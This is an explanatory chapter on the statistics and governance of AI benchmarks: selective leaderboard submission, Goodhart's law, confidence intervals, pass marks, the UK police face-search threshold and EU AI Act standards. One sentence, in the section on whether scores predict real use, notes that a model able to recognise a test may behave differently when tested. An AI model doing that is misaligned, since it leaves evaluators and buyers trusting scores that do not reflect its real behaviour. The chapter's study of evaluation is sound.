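Some leaderboards rely on votes instead of fixed answers. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of a model there and could choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

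Publishing only the best version's rating raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck and the company keeps the highest. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating among 27 identical versions will be about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, 20 points is the difference between winning 50% and 53% of the votes, which can move a model up several places when the leaders are close together.

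Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to the voting data. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received less than a third combined. A company can use such data to train a model in the style that voters like. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test unreleased models.

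Equal access wouldn't remove the statistical problem, because a company that submits more versions would still get more chances to be lucky. A leaderboard can fix this by rating the chosen version only on votes cast after it was selected. It can also publish how many versions each company tried. A model's high rank on one leaderboard is suspect if the model is unremarkable elsewhere.

A company can run 20 benchmarks and advertise only the five best results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* warns that governments without well-designed evaluations may rely on selectively reported information. A buyer can guard against this by naming the benchmarks before asking vendors for scores.

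### Sudden jumps that come from the scoring rule

In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that language models seemed to acquire some abilities abruptly. Small models scored almost zero on a task, while somewhat larger ones did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The whole answer is right only if all ten digits are:

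| Accuracy per digit | Answers with all ten digits right |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but on a graph of the second it seems useless for a long time and then suddenly competent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. When they measured how far each answer on arithmetic tasks was from the correct one, they saw smooth improvement instead of jumps.

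The scoring rule explains many of these jumps but probably not all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even with metrics that give partial credit.

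All-or-nothing scoring can also be what a user needs. An employee whose net pay is wrong by one digit has been paid the wrong amount, so the payroll company should judge an agent by complete fixes. But if it wants to guess whether next year's agents will be good enough, it should also record partial progress, such as the share of tests each attempt passes, because complete fixes may stay near zero until shortly before they become common.

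### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to get worse once they become targets, explains several of these failures. A benchmark score depends partly on the construct and partly on things like familiarity with the question format, memory of the answers and luck. While nobody is trying hard to raise the score, differences between models' scores mostly reflect the construct. Once investors and customers care about the score, developers have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest, and some of those ways leave the construct unchanged.

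Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field works on the same benchmark, researchers keep the techniques that raise the score and drop the rest. Over time, they end up with methods that suit that particular benchmark. The effect resembles contamination, even if nobody cheats and no test question enters the training data.

Contamination and selective submission are the clearest cases of optimisation distorting a benchmark's scores. Wrong answer keys and all-or-nothing scoring are ordinary design mistakes, but optimisation makes a wrong key more harmful. A few broken problems hardly affect the comparison when models solve only 30% of the set. Once the best models have solved nearly all the sound problems, almost the only way to get a higher score is to satisfy the faulty tests.

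An evaluator can notice the law at work only by using a second measure that nobody is optimising. Suppose the payroll company tests each new agent on its old bug reports. In the first year, the best score rises from 40% to 60% on the public benchmark and from 35% to 50% on the company's reports. In the second year, the best public score rises from 60% to 80%, but the best score on the company's reports rises only from 50% to 53%. The public benchmark was a reasonable guide in the first year, when each point gained on it came with 0.75 points on the company's reports, but a much weaker one in the second, when each point came with only 0.15. The company should keep its reports private, since a vendor who had them could optimise for them too.

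### Whether scores predict results in use

The remedies so far make a score a better measure of performance on the test, but real use may still differ from the test. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently when tested, which weakens any inference from the score to real use.

A test of a model alone can be very misleading about what people will achieve with it. Some of the strongest evidence comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group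 without them. The models' results on standard medical questions didn't predict this failure. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for details a patient has left out.

Researchers at Princeton University mention a growing number of field reports of a similar gap for AI agents. The gap can also be in the opposite direction, as it was for the meal planner in NIST's ARIA pilot.

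Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from NLP Benchmarks*, compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the preferences of more than 2,000 people who judged conversations with the same models. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's judgements, but a few of the judgements, including some about safety, correlated negatively with the benchmark scores. The study covers only four models, all versions of Llama 2, and any two measures that improve with model size would correlate strongly in such a small group. People may also prefer a reply that doesn't benefit them.

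These studies conflict less than they seem to, because a benchmark can rank two models correctly and still greatly overstate how useful either will be to its users. Some faults also make the scores wrong without changing the ranking. If 10% of the problems in a benchmark are impossible, a model that should get 80% gets 72% and one that should get 70% gets 63%. The ranking becomes unreliable, however, if one of the models has memorised the answers to the impossible problems.

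Benchmarks are cheap to run, anyone with access to the items can repeat them, and they put many systems on the same scale. A field trial of three coding agents might take the payroll company several months, and better agents might come out before it finished. NIST says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Without benchmarks, the company would have to rely on vendors' demonstrations, which are even easier to choose selectively. The Network suggests using automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool, alongside periodic review by people.

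The company can also test whether a public benchmark predicts anything it cares about. It could have several agents attempt 100 bugs that its programmers have already fixed, then ask the programmers which of the agents' fixes they would accept. If the agents rank in the same order as on the public benchmark, that is some evidence for the benchmark. Three agents are too few to be sure, because their order would match by chance one time in six. With five agents, the chance falls to one in 120.

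## Reporting uncertainty, combining metrics and setting a pass mark

Even a well-chosen benchmark contains only some of the questions its authors could have asked. Suppose a system answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, for a score of 85%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much scores vary for this reason:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

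Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions, so the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 80% to 90%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the system's true score.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many:

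| Questions | 95% interval for a score of 85% |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 75% to 95% |
| 200 | 80% to 90% |
| 1,000 | 83% to 87% |
| 4,900 | 84% to 86% |

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples, but the formula is unreliable on small tests. If a system gets 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small tests and found that such intervals contain the true score less often than they should. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has a slightly longer formula. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%. For 170 out of 200, it is almost the same as the simple interval.

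The formula also assumes the answers are independent. Suppose the evaluator asks each of the 200 questions in five wordings. With 1,000 answers, the formula gives an error of about 2 points either way. But if the system always gets all five wordings right or all five wrong, the test contains only 200 independent results, and the error is still 5 points.

A common remedy is bootstrapping. A program draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The program should draw each question with all five of its wordings, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. Similarly, if a melanoma test has several photographs of each patient, the program should draw patients instead of photographs.

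Mistakes in reporting uncertainty seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 paper by Messing, who found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as the reported one.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, a gap of 2 points on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. An evaluator can find smaller differences by comparing the models question by question. Suppose Model A scores 85% and Model B scores 83% on the same 1,000 questions:

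| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 810 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 130 |

If each model had taken a separate test, the 95% interval for A's lead would run from −1.2 to 5.2 points, so A might not be better at all. But the models had the same result on 940 questions, so those questions don't show which model is better. Of the other 60, A did better on 40 and B on 20. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time. The paired interval for A's lead is 0.5 to 3.5 points.

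The general formula is:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is high when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and this makes the estimated difference between them more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it gives a more powerful test without requiring more data. The evaluator needs both models' results on every question, which is a good reason for developers to publish per-question results as well as averages.

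The gain from pairing varies. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested image models on original and altered versions of the same pictures. Pairing reduced the standard error of the change in accuracy by about 40% for digital corruptions such as noise, but by less than 10% for the most extreme alterations.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 papers and found no evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A larger test might have found a difference. To show that two models are close enough, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check that every difference in the interval is smaller than that. If the buyer choosing between Models A and B doesn't care about gaps below 5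 points, the interval of 0.5 to 3.5 shows that A is better but B is close enough.

Evaluators who make many comparisons also need to allow for luck. In 20 independent comparisons between equally good models at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used a standard correction for comparing several models with one baseline.

### The questions asked and the questions they stand for

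The intervals so far treat the questions as a sample from a larger set. Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know how a model does on the benchmark's own questions. NIST AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) calls this benchmark accuracy. Generalized accuracy is performance on all questions like those in the benchmark. The two need different error calculations, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises.

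For example, suppose a model always answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, answers each of another 20 correctly half the time, and never gets the last 20 right. Its average is again 85%. The uncertainty in its benchmark accuracy comes only from the 20 questions on which its answers vary, while the uncertainty in its generalized accuracy also comes from which 200 questions happened to be chosen.

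| Runs of each question | Error in benchmark accuracy | Error in generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±2.2 points | ±4.9 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 points | ±4.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.4 points |

Running the benchmark more times quickly makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise, but it barely improves the estimate of generalized accuracy, which needs more questions. A buyer nearly always cares about generalized accuracy, because its own users won't ask the benchmark's questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

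NIST demonstrates a way to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and *p* is the chance of a correct answer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method assumes the difficulties follow a bell curve. It estimates the abilities and the spread of the curve from all the models' answers at once. It then averages each model's chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark has. If the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, this model's generalized accuracy is about 78%.

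NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the GLMM gave scores similar to those from simpler methods, but its intervals were narrower. The ordinary formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

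The GLMM also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator could use these estimates to find questions to recheck, such as one labelled easy that nearly every model fails.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks: word problems about tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and writing new ones would reduce it more on the table task.

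The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, and NIST claims the advantage only when the statistical model fits the data well. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but they can't tell from the answers alone whether the questions represent the wider set, and benchmark authors rarely choose questions at random. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 Python projects, so no statistical method can use its results to give a trustworthy interval for how often a system would fix bugs in payroll software.

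### What an average hides

An overall score can be precise and still mislead someone who uses the system for only one kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The estimated rate also varied by type of work between August 1 and October 18, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. A manager who expected the agents to complete about half of the serving-code tasks on their own would find that three quarters needed human help.

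The 79% and 25% show how an average can change even when the agents don't. They aren't a breakdown of the 46%, since they cover a different period and aren't limited to two-to-four-hour tasks. Suppose a laboratory gave its agents only these two types of work, and 40% of the tasks were monitoring. The average would be 47%. If researchers noticed what the agents were good at and raised the share of monitoring to 70%, the average would be 63%. OpenAI reported that the 46% was up from 23% in March, but warned about this kind of effect because researchers may have changed what they delegate.

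### Weighted sums, minimums and separate scores

Averages over different metrics have the same problem. Suppose the payroll company measures three coding agents on two things:

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs fixed | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| Changes that break nothing else | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| Average, equal weights | 85.0% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Average, 70% weight on bugs fixed | 87.0% | 83.4% | 78.7% |
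| Average, 20% weight on bugs fixed | 82.0% | 92.4% | 93.2% |

Each agent wins under one set of weights. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider weighted sums easier to understand than F-scores because the weights are visible, but note that the weights become hard to manage with many metrics. A weighted sum also lets a strength in one area make up for any weakness in another. Percentages can also be a poor scale for weighing one metric against another. Going from 98% to 99.9% on the second metric would cut the number of harmful changes from 20 in 1,000 to 1, but with equal weights would count for no more than fixing another 1.9% of the bugs.

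The company could instead set a minimum for each metric. If it requires 75% of bugs fixed and 95% of changes harmless, only Agent Y passes. Minimums suit failures that nothing else can compensate for, such as paying people the wrong amount. But a narrow miss still counts as a failure, so an agent with 94.9% of changes harmless is rejected however many bugs it fixes. Each added minimum also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten.

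The third option is to report both numbers and leave the weighing to the reader. This preserves the most information and suits a public evaluator whose readers have different needs. But the payroll company would still have to pick an agent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even when metrics are kept separate, someone still has to decide which matter most when setting the minimums.

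As a compromise, NIST's ARIA pilot combined its measurements in "measurement trees", in which ratings of individual conversations feed into scores for each level of testing, which feed into one overall score. NIST describes the technique as transparent and customisable. A reader who doubts an overall score, such as the meal planner's, can check the scores and ratings behind it.

The payroll company should probably set a minimum for harmless changes, then choose the agent that fixes the most bugs among those that pass. It should still publish both numbers internally, in case another department has different priorities.

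### Four bases for a pass mark

The company also needs a reason for choosing 95% instead of 90% or 99%. It could compare the system with whatever does the job now, as Edge Health did when it proposed a pass mark for DERM just above its estimate of dermatologists' score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether to compare the system with an average professional or the best one. They argue that the answer depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while software that adds a check at the family doctor's could be useful with a lower score. This comparison is less useful if the current method is poor or unmeasured. The rail company, for example, probably doesn't know how many good candidates its own screeners reject.

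Another option is to calculate the expected harm, the only one of the four that works for a completely new task. Suppose an airline's staff cost $5 per refund request and make the wrong decision 2% of the time, while an agent costs $0.50. If a wrong decision does $60 of damage on average, the staff cost $5 + 0.02 × $60 = $6.20 per request in total. The agent is cheaper overall if its error rate is below ($6.20 − $0.50) / $60, or 9.5%, so the pass mark would be 90.5%.

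The problem with this calculation is that the airline saves the money while customers suffer most of the extra mistakes. If the airline counted only its own share of the damage, say $20 per mistake, it could accept an error rate of 24.5%. If it decided that customers must be no worse off, the agent would have to match the staff's 98%. The airline can't determine which of these three pass marks is right by measuring costs more carefully.

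A third basis is the state of the art, the best result that current systems achieve. This is useful for rejecting a product that is clearly worse than its rivals at the same price. But meeting it doesn't show that a system is safe, because the best available melanoma detector might still miss too many melanomas. The mark also rises as systems improve, so a product that passes this year could fail next year without getting any worse.

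The last of the four is to fix a rule before testing, so that people can't adjust the mark to fit the result. This doesn't supply a number, so it has to be combined with one of the other three. The rule should cover the metric, the number of test cases, how many attempts the developer gets and how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the mark is 90% and a system scores 92% on 200 cases, with an interval of 88% to 96%. If the rule requires the lower end of the interval to be above the mark, the system fails. With the same score on 1,000 cases, the interval would be 90.3% to 93.7% and the system would pass.

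Using the score alone is lenient, because a system whose true accuracy is exactly 90% would pass about half the time. With three attempts on new cases, it would pass at least once about 88% of the time. Requiring the lower end of the interval to reach the pass mark is safer but requires developers to run larger tests. It is the better choice when passing a bad system would do more harm than delaying a good one.

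Evaluators may learn during a test that a rule they wrote beforehand is foolish. They can still change it if they explain why and then test the system again on new cases.

### Showing that a failure is rare

Some pass marks are limits on rare, serious failures, such as an agent sending a refund to the wrong person. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999^*n*. This falls below 5% at 2,995 trials, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other limits, the required number is about three divided by the limit, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials.

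A single failure doesn't necessarily mean that the rate is too high, but it does mean that the evaluator needs more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

The evaluator should choose a row before starting, because someone who extends the test after every failure gets extra chances to pass.

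The test in the first row requires the fewest trials but rejects many good systems. An agent that fails once in 2,000 times meets the limit comfortably but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. Developers of borderline systems are therefore better off with a longer test that allows a few failures.

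These numbers also depend on the evaluator noticing every failure. A model grader that catches only 40% of failures would need about 7,500 trials without flagging one to support the same conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions work by Feng and colleagues (2026) on calibrating an imperfect AI judge for this purpose.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose an airline cancels many flights on one day in 100, and its agent mishandles 5% of the refunds on those days but none on others. If the number of requests is the same every day, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit. Only about 30 of the 3,000 trials would come from days with many cancellations, so an airline worried about those days needs to test them separately.

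### Which of these choices are value judgements?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting the acceptance threshold look like technical choices but also express values. Selecting a metric means treating some errors as worse than others, as the melanoma examples showed. Balancing metrics means deciding how much of one quality to give up for another, and setting the threshold means deciding how much harm is tolerable. They conclude that no single metric or number can settle whether a system is accurate enough, and want developers to document the values behind each choice.

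They also argue that developers usually want test data with the same mix of people as the real population, but may not have enough data to match sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once. For example, the test data might have the right share of women and the right share of black patients, but hardly any black women. The developer would then learn little from the score or its confidence interval about how well the system works for black women. Choosing which characteristics to match is partly a choice about whose results matter.

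The argument is persuasive, but data can settle a good deal within each choice:

| Choice | What data can settle | What remains a judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting metrics | Which errors occur and what happens afterwards | How bad each consequence is |
| Balancing metrics | How much of one quality the system loses to gain another | Whether the trade is worth it |
| Measuring | How wide the interval is and who is missing from the data | Which gaps to fill first, and how much confidence to require |
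| Setting a threshold | How well the present method does, and whether the system passes | How much harm is acceptable, and to whom |

Measurement is the most technical of the four. A 95% interval that contains the true score only 80% of the time is wrong, whatever one's values. Thresholds depend most on values, as the three pass marks for the airline's agent show.

Data can also show that a disagreement doesn't matter, as the ADNEX results did for doctors with different risk thresholds. Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable, but that is usually easier than agreeing on one.

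### The UK police face-search threshold

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for the face of an unknown suspect. They run around 25,000 searches a month, and a trained operator and an investigating officer check the candidate matches (Home Office, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, 2025).

In September 2024 UK police chiefs learned that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest the wrong people when the suspect was a woman, black, or aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher decision threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. Wilding and Boffey made this public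 in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the trade-off. The laboratory searched about 180,000 photographs for 401 volunteers. The volunteer was in the database in some searches and absent in others, where any match was false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
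| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.90 the software makes no false matches for any group, but it finds 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the black ones.

The laboratory tested only 60 black women, so their false match rate at 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. Wilding and Boffey report that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for black women as for white women. The gap is clearly large, but the ratio is very uncertain because the rate for white women was only 0.1%, with a standard error just as large.

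Suppose half of all suspects are in the database. On the table's figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 80 correct matches over 10,000 searches and prevent 125 searches from returning a false match. Raising it further to 0.90 would lose another 275 correct matches and prevent only 10 more false results. So 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise for anyone who thinks a false match is about as bad as a missed one.

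But the figures don't carry over to real searches. The actual database is about 100 times larger, so there are many more chances of a false match at any threshold. The laboratory's photographs were generally good, while police often have to use CCTV images. The fall from 56% to 14% is also far steeper than any fall in the "right person found" column. No one appears to have published how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, but police forces could find out by recording which candidates their investigations later confirmed.

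Even with that number, the council would have to decide how many missed suspects it would accept to spare one innocent person from appearing on a list, and whether false matches matter more when they fall mainly on black women. It seems to have published no rule for either question before it changed the threshold. The forces that use the system then complained about lost leads, while the people at risk of a false match had no way of knowing about the decision. Even the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it hadn't previously known of the bias.

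The Home Office emphasises in its summary that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the setting is. In the laboratory's results, a rate of over 99% would imply a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches are most unequal.

The Home Office has bought replacement software that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. If the software also finds as many of the right people, police won't have to give up as many leads for fairness. However, "no significant variation" is a weak pass mark, because a small test can miss a real gap. The laboratory didn't find the differences in false matches at 0.85 statistically significant, although the rate was 1.2% for black women and zero for white women. A better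 rule would set the largest acceptable gap before the test and require the whole confidence interval to be below it.

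## How governments and regulators use guidance on metrics

British police chiefs raised the threshold on their face-search software and then lowered it, apparently without publishing a rule for either decision. Laws and contracts can require an organisation to write such rules down. The EU's AI Act requires companies to choose their own metrics and justify them, while New York City specifies the metric that employers must publish for hiring tools. Most other American guidance on metrics is voluntary until a buyer or an agency requires it.

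| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New York City, hiring tools | Voluntary guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the metric | The provider | The city | Whoever adopts the guidance |
| Who sets the pass mark | The provider, before testing | Nobody | The buyer or agency, if anyone |
| Who sees the results | Customers and regulators | The public | Often only the buyer and seller |

### What the AI Act requires

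Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which is usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. For the vendor of the rail company's hiring tool, four parts of the Act deal with metrics:

- Article 9 requires tests before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell customers what accuracy and robustness to expect, and which known circumstances could change them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people.
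- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must declare its accuracy metrics in the instructions.
- Annex IV requires technical documentation with the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. It must also include signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate.

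The EU AI Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds". Before testing a hiring tool, its vendor might require the whole 95% interval for recall to lie above 75%, but it could also set the threshold at 55% and pass easily. A regulator who objected would have to argue that 55% isn't "appropriate" for the tool, and the Act contains no number to compare it with. The vendor would also assess its own compliance, as providers do for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list.

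These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among those uses. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the duties start on August 2, 2028. A melanoma detector would probably be in this group because it is a medical device.

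The new rules also exempt listed systems that are on the market before the start date, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also extends permission to process sensitive personal data for fairness tests beyond providers of high-risk systems, Orrick reports. A company must still show that the processing is strictly necessary, consider synthetic or non-sensitive data first, restrict access and delete the data promptly. The amendment doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

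### What a harmonised standard would add

The vagueness of "appropriate" is partly deliberate. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the EU's ombudsman. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard, reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if satisfied. Following the standard brings the legal benefit known as the presumption of conformity only after it has been cited.

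If a standard on accuracy were cited, the hiring vendor could rely on it instead of defending its own reading of the law. Another vendor could ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way. The presumption of compliance applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. The European Parliament and member states can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

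CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and an extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, came out in 2026. The Commission announced its citation on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

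That standard gives little guidance on which metric to use. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a quality management system, and the draft has clauses on design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The hiring vendor could follow it to show that it has a procedure for setting targets, but doing so would not create a presumption that 55% recall is high enough.

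Companies couldn't use the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, for the same purpose. The European Commission rejected it because its aim and its concept of risk differ from the Act's. Risk in ISO management standards generally means uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, while in the Act it means the chance and severity of harm. A tool that wrongly rejects good job candidates might pose little risk to the vendor's objectives but a serious risk to the candidates.

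The standards on accuracy and robustness are still unfinished. An older catalogue entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has both topics in one document, prEN 18229-2. Accuracy is now Part 4, prEN 18229-4, and robustness is Part 5. DIN began its projects on both parts on August 4, 2026, and neither entry lists a draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as offering terminology, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector, so it probably won't state what recall a melanoma detector needs.

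Many related documents are in progress too, including the drafts on computer vision and bias. The committee has 35 standards under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. One of them is a guide to how the others fit together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Commission had reviewed the guide's final version by February 2026.

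To publish standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard can skip the final formal vote if the public consultation goes well. The committee will then address any comments from the consultation in the next version. If a comment points out that a recommended metric is misleading, companies might still rely on that metric until the revision appears.

The Commission's review criteria could cause further delay. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance objectively. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they listed the level of detail in the technical requirements among the main problems. An accuracy standard that covers every sector will have trouble meeting these criteria because a clinic and an employer need different metrics.

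One solution would be to standardise how providers choose a metric instead of the metric itself. For example, a standard could require each provider to state how many false alarms it considers as bad as one missed case, then choose the metric and decision threshold accordingly. A regulator could check that these choices follow from the number and separately question whether the number is reasonable.

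If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". It had no plan to do so when it replied to the ombudsman in February 2026, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. These could be more specific about metrics, since they would apply to a narrower range of products.

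### The complaint about closed drafting

The people who write these standards work mostly in private. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that defining bias or fairness isn't simply a technical matter, and that independent experts and civil society have almost no say. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents of the experts who write the standards, and consultants to disclose their clients.

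The group relied on a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and a 2024 judgment in which it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The European Commission replied that a standard has no such legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that the 2024 ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It added that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that anyone can comment during the public consultation.

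The two sides also disagree about who dominates the committee. The Commission points to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. That is weak evidence against the complaint, because the membership list doesn't show who employs each expert, and an "independent" consultant may have industry clients. But "almost no say" seems too strong, because a body that represents small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness.

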